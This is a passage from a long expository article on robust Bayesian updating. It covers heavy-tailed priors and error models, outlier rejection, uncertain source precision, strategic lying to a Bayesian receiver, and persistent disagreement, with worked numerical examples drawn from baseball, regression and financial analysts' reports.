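This also changes the meaning of the linear weight in the table, σ0/(σ0 + σε). In the Gaussian case, the weight describes how far toward the report the investor believes the truth lies. In the Cauchy case, it is the probability, for a distant report, that the analyst is approximately right. If the prior is nine times as wide as the noise, a report of 1,000% moves her estimate to 900%, but she believes there is a 90% chance that growth is near 1,000% and a 10% chance that it is near zero. Chen and Zaman classify both cases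 as DeGroot's model because they compare only posterior means. The difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to buy shares, but asking for the investor's best estimate would not reveal it.

### Protecting real exceptions

Statisticians often choose heavy-tailed priors to avoid treating a real exception as an error. In the standard example, from the 1970s, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of it. A player's early average is a noisy signal of his ability, and the spread of ability among players acts as the prior. With a Gaussian prior, the best prediction moves every player the same fraction of the way towards the group's average of .265, which improves the predictions overall.

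Roberto Clemente had the best early average, .400. The method predicted .290 for the rest of the season, but he batted .346. Efron later used the name "Clemente problem" for the difficulty of keeping such players' estimates from being pulled too far towards the average. A wider Gaussian prior would not solve this, because it would also weaken the pull on ordinary players' estimates.

*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) repeats the analysis with Laplace and Cauchy priors that have the same quartiles as the Gaussian. The prediction for Clemente rises to .304 with the Laplace and .314 with the Cauchy, and the mean squared error over all 18 players falls by 1% and 5% respectively. Only three of the paper's models, all with Cauchy-based priors, give 80% prediction intervals that contain .346.

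This evidence is weaker than it appears. The Cauchy prior reduces Clemente's squared error by about twice as much as it reduces the total, so the predictions for the other 17 players get slightly worse overall. Thurman Munson, for example, started at .178 and finished at .316, but the Cauchy prior lowered his prediction from .245 to .238 because a poor start is more likely to be real under that prior. The model with the lowest overall error uses an even heavier-tailed prior, yet it predicts only .291 for Clemente. Two standard measures of predictive fit slightly favor the Gaussian priors, though by much less than their margins of error. The data cover only 18 players in one season and are known for including one exceptional player, so they can't establish how heavy the tail of batting ability is.

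Pericchi and Perez also show that a heavy-tailed prior can be replaced by a different loss function. Suppose a forecaster has a Gaussian prior but multiplies the squared error for each player by a weight w(θ) that depends on his true ability. The best prediction is then

E[w(θ) θ | x] / E[w(θ) | x]

If w(θ) is the Cauchy density divided by the Gaussian prior density, multiplying the prior by these weights gives a Cauchy prior, so the prediction equals the posterior mean under that prior. A forecaster who thinks exceptional players are common therefore makes the same predictions as one who thinks they are rare but gives more weight to errors about them.

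Kulkarni and colleagues work out how quickly heavy-tailed priors release an extreme observation when the noise is Gaussian. For a single quantity whose prior has a smooth power-law tail with credence c, the estimate falls short of the observation by approximately

cσε²/d

A Cauchy prior has c = 2, which gives the entry in the table. The shortfall halves each time the deviation doubles, and in the limit the expected squared error is σε², the same as for the raw observation. Under a Laplace prior with scale σ0, the shortfall never vanishes, and the expected squared error tends to σε² + σε⁴/σ0². If σ0 equals the noise's standard deviation, this limit is twice the expected squared error of the raw observation.

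Clemente was far from this limit. On Efron and Morris's scale, where sampling noise has a standard deviation of one, his early average was only about two units above the group's. At that distance, luck could still plausibly explain his lead, and it accounts for most of the lead even under the Cauchy prior.

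## One outlier among several reports

With several reports instead of one, the investor can judge each report against the others as well as against her prior. Suppose a receiver has six reports of the same quantity. Five are 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 2.2, which average 1.5, and the sixth is z. The receiver's prior is flat, favoring no value over any other, and the errors have a scale of 1.

If she assumes Gaussian errors, her estimate is the average of all six reports. When the sixth report, z, is 25.5, the average is 5.5, which is more than twice the largest of the first five reports and 20 below the sixth. Her posterior standard deviation is 1/√6, or 0.41, whatever the values of the reports. She is therefore 95% sure the quantity lies between 4.7 and 6.3, a range that contains none of the six reports.

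The table compares this to Student t errors with five degrees of freedom. The last column gives the sixth report's pull, which is its score at the t estimate.

| Sixth report | Gaussian estimate | t estimate | Pull under t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.61 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 1.83 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.92 | 1.68 | 0.67 |
| 25.5 | 5.50 | 1.57 | 0.25 |

As z grows without limit, the t estimate tends to 1.51, the value that the first five reports give on their own.

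With a flat prior, the most probable value is where the six scores add up to zero, and here the posterior mean is close to it. With five degrees of freedom, the t score peaks at an error of √5, so the sixth report's pull on the estimate grows until the report is about 2.2 above the estimate, then weakens as the report moves farther away. Near 1.5, the combined score of the other five falls by about 4.2 for each unit that the estimate rises, so a pull of 0.25 from the sixth raises the estimate by only 0.06, from 1.51 to 1.57.

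### How agreeing reports add up

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether reports arrive together or one at a time, so the first five reports act as a prior for the sixth. Each t density here has credence 6. Multiplying five of them adds their powers, so the prior for the sixth report has credence 30.

The credences of any set of independent reports that agree with one another add up in the same way. When two groups disagree badly enough, the receiver sides with the group that has the larger total. If all the reports have the same credence, the receiver sides with the majority.

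A prior's credence counts in the same way as a report's. Suppose an investor's prior is a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, which has credence 9, and each analyst's errors are Cauchy, with credence 2. If four analysts report the same figure, their total credence is 8, and she eventually rejects all four reports as that figure moves further from her prior. If a fifth analyst agrees, the total rises to 10, and she eventually follows the reports instead of her prior.

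"Eventually" can mean a very long way out. If k analysts all report x, the odds that they are about right are roughly

f(x) × ∫ ℓ(u)^k du / ℓ(x)^k

With both scales equal to one percentage point, the odds in favor of four analysts are about 4,400/x. If they all report growth of 100%, the odds are 44 to 1 in their favor, and the odds favor her prior only when the reported growth exceeds 4,400%. With three analysts, whose credences total 6, the odds start to favor her prior at about 17%. Adding up credences shows which side the odds favor in the limit, but when the totals are as close as 8 and 9, she is unlikely to see a report anywhere near that limit.

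The addition is also valid only if the analysts' errors are independent given the true figure, because otherwise she can't multiply their likelihoods. Five independent reports of 100% give odds of about 380,000 to 1 that growth is close to 100%. If four of the analysts copied the fifth, she has only one Cauchy report, and the odds are about 7 billion to 1 against that.

Under Laplace errors, every report pulls the estimate toward itself with the same force, 1/σε, however extreme it is, so agreeing outliers never lose their influence. With a flat prior, the most probable value is therefore the median. Desgagné gives the example of nine reports: 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and four copies of a very large x. The four outliers balance the four lowest reports, so the estimate is 50, the largest of the ordinary reports. Rejecting the outliers completely would give about 30.

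### When the noise scale is also unknown

The receiver in these examples knows how noisy the reports are. More often, she has to estimate the noise from how much the reports disagree. An outlier could then mean either that one report is bad or that all of them are noisier than she thought.

If the noise has scale σ, the density of a report x is (1/σ) f((x − θ)/σ), where f is the density for a scale of one. For t errors and a very distant report, this is proportional to

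σ^ν / |x|^(ν+1)

The state θ has dropped out, so the outlier no longer affects her view of θ directly. But the factor σ^ν remains, so the outlier still favors large scales. With ν = 10, an extreme outlier favors a scale of 2 over a scale of 1 by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Statisticians call this partial robustness, as opposed to whole robustness, where an outlier has no effect at all.

To remove the trace, one needs heavier tails. A density that falls as |z|^(−p) leaves a factor of σ^(p−1), which disappears only at p = 1. A tail of 1/|z| has infinite total probability, however, so no distribution can have it. Desgagné's solution is to divide by a power of the logarithm:

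f(z) ∝ 1 / (|z| (log |z|)^β), with β > 1

This is just enough to make the total probability finite, and the outlier's trace still vanishes in the limit. One version, the log-Pareto-tailed normal, has exactly the standard normal density between −1.96 and 1.96, which covers 95% of the probability, and tails of this kind with β = 4.08 outside that range. Gagnon, Desgagné and Bédard (2019), in *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression*, describe such tails as "almost" necessary for whole robustness, because the Cauchy's inverse-square tail is too light and a 1/|z| tail would have infinite total probability.

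Desgagné proves that with these tails, the joint posterior for θ and σ converges to the one based on the ordinary reports alone if the ordinary reports outnumber both the outliers above them and the outliers below them, counted separately. The result therefore holds for six ordinary reports with five outliers far above them and five far below. If all the outliers are on the same side, the ordinary reports must make up more than half of the total.

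Desgagné illustrates this at finite distances with the 21 integers from −10 to 10 and one added observation, which moves from 0 to 100. The table gives the maximum likelihood estimates when the added observation is at 100. Without it, the estimates would be 0 for the center and, under Gaussian errors, 6.06 for the scale.

| Assumed errors | Center | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.55 | 21.65 |
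| Student t, ν = 10 | 0.35 | 8.44 |
| Log-Pareto-tailed normal | 0.05 | 6.28 |

Under the log-Pareto model, the extra observation raises the center most, to about 0.8, when its value is about 16. Under t errors, the center also returns to 0 as the observation moves further out, but the scale keeps rising towards 8.71.

Under the log-Pareto model, an outlier's effect on the inferred scale fades very slowly. An outlier 100 units away favors a scale of 2 over a scale of 1 by a factor of (log 100/log 50)^4.08, or 1.95. At a million units, the factor is still 1.23. With Cauchy errors, the factor is 2 at any great distance, so at 100 units the log-Pareto model is barely better than the Cauchy. Its advantage over the t model in the table comes mostly from setting ν = 10 for the t model, which gives a factor of about 1,000.

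### Outliers in regression

In regression, each report concerns a different case, and the receiver wants to know how the outcome depends on observable characteristics. Gagnon and colleagues simulated the values of 50 houses from their living area, land area and neighborhood, with errors whose standard deviation was $40,000. They then replaced three of the houses with outliers: a damaged house, a typing error and an eco-friendly house worth $1 million. The estimated standard deviation of the errors was $96,500 with a Gaussian model and $47,900 with a log-Pareto model. Without the outliers, both models gave about $43,000. The eco-friendly house's value was not a mistake, but it too had little influence on the log-Pareto estimates, because that model discounts values only according to how far they are from the general pattern.

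Their theorem extends Desgagné's result to regression with p coefficients and n observations, as long as there are at most n/2 − (p − ½) outliers. With the 50 houses and four coefficients, the theorem allows up to 21. Its proof is long. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) gives a shorter one that also covers power-law tails. The shorter proof assumes a common type of prior, in which the coefficients are Gaussian given the noise scale.

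Suppose the outliers lie at a distance of about ω from the other data. The proof splits the possible regression lines into two groups. Lines in the first group stay within ω/2 of zero at every data point, so each outlier is at least ω/2 away from them. For these lines, the outliers' effect on the posterior has a bound that does not depend on ω, so the proof can take the limit inside the integral in Bayes' rule. The remaining lines need very large coefficients, which the prior makes exponentially improbable. This outweighs the advantage these lines gain by passing closer to the outliers, which grows only as a power of ω. The light-tailed prior simplifies the proof, but it can distort the estimates if it conflicts with the bulk of the data.

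The proof also shows how many outliers a power-law model can withstand. When σ is very large, each ordinary observation contributes a factor of about 1/σ to the likelihood, while each outlier contributes σ^α, where α is the tail index. The ordinary observations hold the scale down only if they outnumber the outliers by more than α to one, so the share of outliers must be below

1/(α + 1)

For t errors with ten degrees of freedom, the limit on the share of outliers is one in eleven. With four degrees of freedom it is one in five, and for Cauchy errors it is one half. In Gagnon's experiment with 20 observations and ten degrees of freedom, moving one observation far away had little lasting effect on the estimated slope. When three observations moved together, the slope changed almost as much as it would have under Gaussian errors. If the receiver had known the scale, three outliers among 20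 reports of a single quantity would not have pulled the estimate away from the majority.

Even a tolerable outlier leaves the receiver less certain than deleting it would. *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (Gagnon and Hayashi, 2022) compares the posterior after one of 20 observations has moved infinitely far away with the posterior after deleting that observation. With ten degrees of freedom, the standard deviation of the slope is 0.072 with the outlier and 0.040 after deleting it. With four degrees of freedom, it is 0.045 with the outlier and 0.038 after deleting it.

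### What robustness costs if the errors are Gaussian

A receiver who assumes heavy tails gives less weight to reports that lie farther from the rest. If the errors are Gaussian, those reports are as informative as the others, and discounting them wastes some of their information. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, the variance of the best estimate divided by the variance of the estimate used.

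Under Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the best estimate from n reports is the mean, whose variance is σ²/n. A receiver who assumes Laplace errors ends up at or near the median instead. In large samples the variance of the median is 1/(4n f(0)²), where f(0) is the density of the errors at zero. For Gaussian errors f(0) is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the variance is πσ²/(2n), and the efficiency is

(σ²/n) / (πσ²/(2n)) = 2/π ≈ 0.64

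Someone who takes the median of 100 reports does only as well as someone who averages 64. The median depends on whether each report is above or below the estimate but not on how far away it is, even for reports close to the center, where the distance is informative.

Student t errors can lose much less efficiency. Gagnon and Hayashi prove that in large samples the variance of the t estimate is a fixed multiple of the least-squares variance, and that this multiple approaches one as the degrees of freedom increase. The efficiencies below apply when the receiver estimates the scale from the same data.

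| Assumed errors | Efficiency under Gaussian errors | Share of outliers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (ν = 1) | 60% | below 1/2 |
| Student t, ν = 4 | 89% | below 1/5 |
| Student t, ν = 10 | 97% | below 1/11 |

Gagnon and Hayashi recommend about four degrees of freedom. This looks sensible for someone who expects an occasional bad report, since it wastes about a tenth of the data in the worst case. It would be a poor choice for someone who expects a quarter of her reports to be wild, because the model would then break down. Another drawback, according to Gagnon, is that heavy-tailed models have no simple formula for the posterior, so statisticians have to approximate it by simulation.

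In Desgagné's simulations with 30 Gaussian reports and no contamination, the Gaussian, log-Pareto and t (ν = 10) models all had a mean squared error of 0.03 for the center. When each report had a 5% chance of coming from a distribution centered eight standard deviations away, the error rose to 0.29 for the Gaussian model, 0.09 for the t model and 0.07 for the log-Pareto model. For the scale, the errors were 1.14, 0.30 and 0.09, so the log-Pareto model's heavier tails improved on the t model mainly in estimating the scale.

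### Changing the updating rule instead

All of these methods keep Bayes' rule and change what the receiver assumes about errors. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker proposed a more radical change in 2016, known as generalized Bayesian updating. The receiver replaces the log-likelihood with a loss function, which says how heavily to penalize each possible state for failing to match the reports:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × total loss)

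The weight w sets how much the reports count relative to the prior. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood and w = 1, the update is Bayes' rule. Bissiri and colleagues showed that the general update is also coherent when the loss does not come from a probability model.

Gagnon and Desgagné (2026), in *Reconciliating Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, use this freedom to adopt a loss that non-Bayesian statisticians have used since the 1970s, Tukey's biweight. For a report r scale units from the candidate state, the loss is

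1 − (1 − (r/k)²)³ if |r| ≤ k, and 1 if |r| > k

The usual choice is k = 4.685, which gives 95% efficiency under Gaussian errors. The loss is constant beyond k, so a report farther than that from the estimate has zero weight. In the six-report example, the sixth report has no effect once it exceeds about 6.2, and the most probable value is then 1.51. Under t errors, a sixth report of 10 still raised the estimate to 1.68.

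No error distribution can lead a receiver to ignore distant reports completely, as the biweight does. Its density would have to level off at a positive height, so the area under it would be infinite. A receiver who uses a proper probability model can therefore only approach this behavior.

Gagnon and Desgagné argue that this matters in practice, and give two examples. The first is an experiment that measured how long rats took to cross a box after different numbers of electric shocks. The Gaussian model gave a slope of −0.57, while the generalized posterior gave −0.41, close to the Gaussian slope with the outliers removed. The log-Pareto model stayed visibly closer to the outliers. However, t errors with about one degree of freedom, which are proper, did as well as the biweight. The log-Pareto model therefore seems to have failed because of the shape of its density rather than any general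 limit on proper models.

The second example is more favorable to the biweight. An insurer predicts future claims by fitting a 20-parameter model to 55 past payments, two of which are outliers. The biweight multiplies expected payments five years after an accident by 1.30, compared with 1.09 under the log-Pareto model, and the t model follows the outliers even more. But 1.09 is well within the generalized posterior's 95% interval, which runs from about 0.84 to 1.84. Nobody knows the true value in either example. The measure of success is closeness to the Gaussian estimate without the outliers, which assumes that discarding them was right.

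The method also lacks several things that an error model would supply. The receiver has to estimate the noise scale separately, because the generalized posterior becomes unstable if she estimates it together with the other unknowns. She also has to choose w, which Gagnon and Desgagné set to about 4.8 to match the Gaussian model on clean data. With w = 1, the intervals would be about 2.2 times too wide. Without an error distribution, she can't say how likely the next report is to be wildly wrong.

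The method also has trouble when several agreeing reports conflict with the prior. Gagnon and Desgagné note that it requires a proper prior, which may conflict with the data. Because the loss never exceeds 1, a single report can change the odds between two states by a factor of at most e^4.83, or about 125. Agreeing reports multiply these factors, but the product stays fixed as the reports move further from the prior, while the prior density keeps falling. Any proper prior therefore outweighs any fixed number of reports, even unanimous ones, if they are far enough away. If the scale is known to be one point, the earlier prior of credence 9 outweighs five analysts who agree on a figure above about 37%. Five independent Cauchy reports would have overturned that prior, and would have done so more decisively the further they were from it.

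## Uncertain reliability, bias and misleading reports

Assuming heavy-tailed errors gives sensible answers when a report is extreme, but that isn't a reason to believe such errors occur. De Finetti's 1961 argument gives one. Suppose the investor thinks each analyst's report has a Gaussian error with its own variance, which she doesn't know. A report far from her expectations is then evidence about its variance as well as about profits. Large errors come mostly from imprecise reports, so the further a report is from her expectations, the more likely it is to be imprecise and the less weight it deserves.

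The argument holds only if each report has its own variance. If the six reports in the earlier example shared one unknown variance, the outlier at 25.5 would make them all look equally unreliable. The estimate would stay at their average, but the receiver would be less sure of it.

### Student t errors from random precision

Let r = (x − θ)/σε be the standardized residual, the error in scale units, and let τ multiply the report's precision. For a given τ, the error density is proportional to

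√τ × exp(−τr²/2)

Suppose the receiver's belief about τ is a gamma distribution with a mean of one, whose density is proportional to τ^(ν/2 − 1) × exp(−ντ/2). Multiplying the two gives

τ^((ν+1)/2 − 1) × exp(−τ(ν + r²)/2)

Integrating this over τ gives a result proportional to (ν + r²)^(−(ν+1)/2), which is the Student t density with ν degrees of freedom. As a function of τ, the same product is another gamma distribution, so it also shows what the receiver would believe about the report's precision if she knew the error. The mean of that distribution is

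E[τ | r] = (ν + 1)/(ν + r²)

The t score is the Gaussian score multiplied by this number, so a receiver who assumes t errors treats each report as Gaussian with a weight equal to its expected precision.

| Residual r | ν = 1 (Cauchy) | ν = 4 | ν = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.10 |

A report within one scale unit of the truth gets a weight above one, because its accuracy suggests it is more precise than average. In the six-report example, with five degrees of freedom, the report of 25.5 gets a weight of about 0.01.

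The gamma distribution is convenient, but other beliefs about precision may be more realistic. In *Dealing with Duff Data*, the physicist Sivia considers laboratories that quote a margin of error based on ideal conditions. One approach treats the quoted margin as a lower bound and spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of the true margin. With no upper bound, the resulting likelihood falls only as 1/|ε|, which is too slow for a proper distribution. A second approach, proposed by Box and Tiao in 1968, assumes that most measurements are as good as claimed and a few are much worse.

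Sivia tested both approaches on simulated data that came from a line with a slope of 10 and included outliers. Least squares, which assumes Gaussian errors of the quoted size, gave a slope of −1.5 ± 0.8. The lower-bound approach gave 10.0 ± 1.7 and the good-and-bad approach gave 9.7 ± 0.9. When Sivia estimated a mean from data without outliers, the lower-bound approach gave almost the same estimate as least squares but roughly doubled the margin of error.

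### News of uncertain precision

K. R. Subramanyam applied the same mechanism to financial news in 1996. Hautsch, Hess and Müller (2008), in *Price Adjustment to News with Uncertain Precision*, set out this model and extend it. Traders have a Gaussian prior with precision ρF. The news equals the state plus a Gaussian error, so before it arrives its distribution is also Gaussian, with a precision ρA that cannot exceed ρF. If traders know ρA, a surprise S moves their estimate by S × ρA/ρF, which is the usual linear rule. If they don't, they use its expected value given the surprise:

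θ1 − θ0 = S × E[ρA | S]/ρF

The expected precision falls as the surprise grows in either direction, so small surprises get a proportionally stronger response than large ones. Differentiating gives the effect of a slightly larger surprise:

E[ρA | S]/ρF − S² × Var[ρA | S]/ρF

The first term is the ordinary response to the news, and the second is the loss of trust in it. When the second term is larger, a bigger surprise moves the estimate less.

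Suppose the investor's prior has a mean of 0% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. She thinks 90% of reports are careful, with an error standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 10% are careless, with an error standard deviation of 5 points.

| Report | Probability that it is careful | Opinion shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 0.77 |
| 2% | 90% | 1.45 |
| 3% | 57% | 1.42 |
| 4% | 8% | 0.41 |
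| 5% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| 10% | almost zero | 0.38 |
| 50% | almost zero | 1.92 |

At 3%, the two terms are 0.47 and 1.28, so raising the report by a tenth of a point lowers her estimate by 0.08 points. Beyond about 5%, the shift starts to grow again because she is by then sure that the report is careless, and she responds to it linearly, as she would to any Gaussian source with an error of 5 points. The shift vanishes only if she thinks a report could be arbitrarily imprecise, as the gamma distribution allows by giving some probability to precisions close to zero.

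Hautsch and colleagues also state that investors always respond proportionally less to a larger surprise if the prior is a mixture of Gaussians, even a fat-tailed one. This cannot be true in general when the error is independent of the state. A Cauchy prior is such a mixture, but if an investor is nearly certain of the news's precision, the fraction of the surprise she accepts rises towards one as the surprise grows.

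### Sources that sometimes know nothing

A careless report still depends on the truth. An analyst who has read the wrong company's accounts produces a figure that doesn't depend on it at all. Chen and Zaman cover this with a mixture signal. With probability φ the report is the state plus noise, and otherwise it comes from a density g(x) that is the same for every state:

ℓ(x | θ) = φ ℓ(x − θ) + (1 − φ) g(x)

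To find the posterior mean, multiply by the prior and integrate. Let J(x) be the density of x among informative reports, and θ* the estimate the receiver would reach if she knew the report was informative. The informative part contributes φJ(x)θ* to the numerator of the posterior mean and φJ(x) to the denominator. In the other part g(x) comes outside the integral, which leaves the prior mean, so it contributes (1 − φ)g(x)θ0 and (1 − φ)g(x). Therefore

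θ1 = αθ* + (1 − α)θ0

α = φJ(x) / [φJ(x) + (1 − φ)g(x)]

The weight α is the posterior probability that the report is informative. Chen and Zaman prove this for any prior and any number of uninformative components.

For a direct comparison with the careless analyst, suppose 90% of reports are again careful, but the other 10% describe the wrong company. Let their density be Gaussian with mean zero and variance 26, which is also the variance of careless reports in the previous example. For a report of 3%, J is 0.00975 and g is 0.0658, so

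α = 0.9 × 0.00975 / (0.9 × 0.00975 + 0.1 × 0.0658) = 0.57

If she knew the report was careful, her estimate would be 2.4%, so it is now 0.57 × 2.4%, or 1.37%, which is close to the 1.42% in the previous example. For a report of 50%, her estimate is zero to many decimal places, instead of 1.92%. The two investors expect the same distribution of reports and are equally suspicious of each one. They disagree only about whether a bad report still contains some information about the truth.

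The idea of a source that may know nothing comes from *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models* (Martins, 2009). In this model, people exchange opinions between 0 and 1, and each thinks the other's opinion may be a random number drawn evenly from that range. Martins simulated 10,000 people whose uncertainty stayed fixed. With a standard deviation of 0.02 they settled into seven separate opinions, and with 0.1 they all agreed, much as in the bounded-confidence models. When people also became more certain after each conversation, most ended up near the middle but stopped influencing one another, and a few stayed far away.

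Martins's formula makes people stop listening to each other too soon because it miscalculates α, the probability that the other person knows something. It counts only one person's uncertainty, although both people's uncertainty contributes to the gap between their opinions. Suppose two people with standard deviations of 0.02 disagree by 0.06, and each initially gives the other a 70% chance of knowing something. The formula lowers that probability to 34%, while the exact calculation raises it to 78%. A simulation using the exact calculation might therefore leave fewer separate groups.

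When uninformative reports cluster around one value, an investor can ignore an extreme report yet respond to a more extreme one. In an example from Chen and Zaman, the prior and the noise are Gaussian with unit scales, and half of all reports are uninformative and come from a Gaussian centered at 5 with a standard deviation of one. If the investor suspects that half of analysts repeat a stock forecast of about 5%, she ignores a report of 10%, but a report of 20% raises her estimate to 10%. A report of 10% is five standard deviations from the stock forecast and seven from what she expects of an informed analyst. At 20%, the distances are 15 and 14, so the report is more likely to have come from an informed analyst. This comparison of two nearly impossible events depends entirely on Gaussian tails, and a real investor would do better to doubt her model.

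### Known and unknown bias

A wild error is as likely to be too high as too low, whereas an analyst who always overstates growth by the same amount b misleads in one direction. If the investor knows b, she can subtract it and respond to a report x as she would to an unbiased report of x − b. This shifts her whole response curve to the right by b.

If b is 3 points and both distributions are Gaussian with unit scales, a report of 2% is equivalent to an unbiased report of −1% and lowers her estimate by 0.5 points. Any report between 0% and 3% moves her estimate away from the reported figure. Chen and Zaman offer this as an explanation of the backfire effect, in which people who hear an opposing view become more attached to their own. On this account, the effect disappears for reports above 3%, because a report of 4% from an analyst who usually adds 3 points suggests that profits have risen.

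Under Cauchy noise, knowing that a source exaggerates can make an extreme report more persuasive. Someone who knows that an analyst always adds 3 points treats a report of 10% as 7%, and her estimate moves by 0.30 points instead of the 0.20 it would move if she took the report at face value.

If she doesn't know the bias exactly, repetition stops helping. Suppose her belief about it is Gaussian with variance κ², and the analyst issues n reports with independent Gaussian errors. The fraction of the average deviation that she accepts, after subtracting the expected bias, is

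σ0² / (σ0² + κ² + σε²/n)

More reports shrink the last term toward zero but don't reduce κ². If she is as uncertain about the bias as about profits, her estimate never moves more than halfway toward what the analyst reports, however many reports she gets from the same analyst.

### The most effective lie

A liar who knows how the investor responds can choose the report that moves her estimate furthest. Suppose the liar wants to raise it, and the investor's prior and the errors she assumes both have a scale of one. By the response curves worked out earlier, a single lie can raise her estimate without limit if she assumes Gaussian errors. With Laplace errors, the limit is one point, but exaggerating more doesn't reduce the effect. With Cauchy errors, the most effective lie is a report near 2.5%, which raises her estimate by 0.75 points, and a higher report raises it less.

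Heavy tails therefore limit how far a single lie can move her, but they don't protect her from moderate lies. A false report of 1% moves her almost as far under Cauchy errors as under Gaussian ones. The limit is also higher if she trusts the source more. If she thought its Cauchy errors had a scale of 0.1 instead of 1, the most effective lie would still be only about 2.6%, but it would move her by 1.9 points.

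These figures assume that she doesn't expect anyone to lie. If she knew that every sender wanted to raise her estimate as far as possible and could claim anything without effort or penalty, no report could be more persuasive than another. If one were, every sender would use it whatever the truth, and she would learn nothing from it.

In an intermediate case, 10% of senders are liars who ignore the truth, and the rest are honest with Cauchy errors. If all the liars reported exactly 2.5%, she would recognize that figure as a lie and ignore it, so a liar would do better to report 2.4%. The liars must therefore spread their reports over a range in which every report moves her equally far.

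Call that common shift c. Let q be the share of liars, g(x) the density of their reports, m(x) the density of honest reports and h(x) the shift that an honest report would produce. A liar's report doesn't depend on the state, so the mixture formula applies, and setting the shift equal to c gives

q g(x) = (1 − q) m(x) [h(x)/c − 1]

wherever h(x) is greater than c. Since g must integrate to one, this equation determines c. With 10% liars, c is about 0.43 points, and the liars' reports range from about 1% to 5%. Her response follows the usual Cauchy curve up to a report of 1%, stays flat until 5%, and then declines as before. Expecting liars thus reduces the effect of the best lie from 0.75 points to 0.43. It reduces the effect of an honest report of 2.5% by the same amount.

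### When the extreme report is true

A receiver who discounts extreme reports will sometimes dismiss a correct one. If profits really have risen by 10% and an analyst reports exactly that, the investor who assumes Cauchy errors hardly changes her estimate. *Rejection of Outliers* (Anscombe, 1960) treats rules for discarding distant readings as insurance policies rather than significance tests. On this view, a receiver should compare what she loses by discounting good reports with what she gains by discounting bad ones. The comparison depends on how often extreme reports are wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

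She can also look for evidence about the report other than its size. Hautsch and colleagues model traders who see a separate, noisy indicator of the news's precision, such as the sample size of a survey or the reputation of an auditor. They prove that the response to any given surprise rises with this indicator.

The gain can be large for extreme reports. In the example with careful and careless analysts, a report of 4% moves the investor by 0.41 points, because she thinks it probably came from a careless analyst. If she knew this analyst was careful 99.9% of the time instead of 90%, the same report would move her by 2.93 points. For a report of 1%, the same increase in reliability would raise the shift only from 0.77 to 0.80 points.

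Independent corroboration works about as well. If a second ordinary analyst also reports 4%, the two reports together move her estimate by 2.93 points, seven times as far as the first report alone. Two careless analysts would rarely agree so closely, so their agreement is evidence that both were careful, unless one copied the other.

### One report, two investors

Doubt about a report's precision can also make two people disagree more after reading it. When both know the precision and have Gaussian priors of equal width, a report always brings their estimates closer together. *Financial Information and Diverging Beliefs* (Armstrong, Heinle and Luneva, 2019) shows that investors' estimates can move further apart when they don't know the precision, and uses trading volume to test this prediction.

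Suppose one investor expects growth of 0% and another 2%, each with a standard deviation of one point, and both hear a report of 5%. According to the table for careful and careless reports, the first investor's surprise of 5 points moves her estimate to 0.20%, while the second's surprise of 3 points moves hers to 3.42%. The gap between them grows from 2 points to 3.2 because the first has concluded that the report is careless, while the second still thinks it is probably careful. Their estimates move apart in this way wherever a larger surprise produces a smaller shift.

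### Disagreement after unlimited evidence

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that such disagreements need not disappear as evidence accumulates. Detecting nuclear residue at three sites in a country would be strong evidence of a secret weapons program, but detecting it at every site would suggest that the instruments were responding to something else. People who are even slightly unsure how evidence relates to the truth may therefore interpret the same complete record differently.

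In the simplest version of their model, the state is A or B, and two people watch an endless public sequence of signals, each either a or b, from which both learn the long-run frequency of a. Neither is certain what frequency each state would produce, so each person has one probability distribution for it under A and another under B. A person's final odds on A are her prior odds multiplied by the density under A divided by the density under B, both taken at the observed frequency.

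Suppose the first person expects about 75% a-signals under A and 25% under B, the second expects about 60% and 40%, and both start with even odds. The observed frequency turns out to be 75%. The first person becomes almost certain of A. For the second, the frequency is 15 points from what she expected under A and 35 points from what she expected under B. If her density falls as the inverse square of the distance, her odds on A are

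(35/15)² = 5.4 to 1

She still gives B a probability of 16%, and more data cannot change this. Starting out more confident in her expected frequencies would not help either, because narrowing a power-law distribution reduces both densities by the same factor. Narrowing does help with Gaussian beliefs, where halving the standard deviation from 10 percentage points to 5 raises the odds from about 148 to 1 to about 485 million to 1.

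Acemoglu and colleagues prove the general result for distributions that narrow around each person's expected frequencies. As this uncertainty shrinks, each person becomes almost sure that they will learn the state. If the tails are power laws and the two people's expected frequencies differ, each also becomes almost sure that a substantial disagreement will remain. If the tails are rapidly varying, meaning that they fall faster than any power, the disagreement vanishes. The published paper mistakenly swaps these two conclusions where it lists them, but they are correct in its derivation and in a 2008 draft by Acemoglu and colleagues.

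The tails in this theorem are those of each person's beliefs about the long-run frequency of signals. The signals take only two values, so they have no tails. A heavy tail is not enough to cause disagreement. The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its tail falls faster than any power, so it leads to agreement by the paper's definition, although the introduction lists it among the distributions that do not lead to agreement.

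The disagreement shrinks as the two people's expected frequencies get closer, and it may take a long time to appear. If two people would agree in the limit without uncertainty about the signals, then with little enough uncertainty their beliefs stay close for any given length of time before they separate. However, for every model without such uncertainty, adding an arbitrarily small amount of it can prevent agreement. The proof uses beliefs with sharp peaks, so this result doesn't depend on power-law tails.

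### Learning whether a source is informative

A related problem is whether an outside observer can find out that a source is uninformative. In *Learning about informativeness*, Huang (2024) studies people who take turns choosing between two actions, such as buying or not buying a product whose quality is good or bad. Each person sees all earlier choices and receives a private signal. All the signals come from the same source, which is either informative or pure noise. The observer sees only the actions, not the signals, whose distribution would always reveal which kind of source it is.

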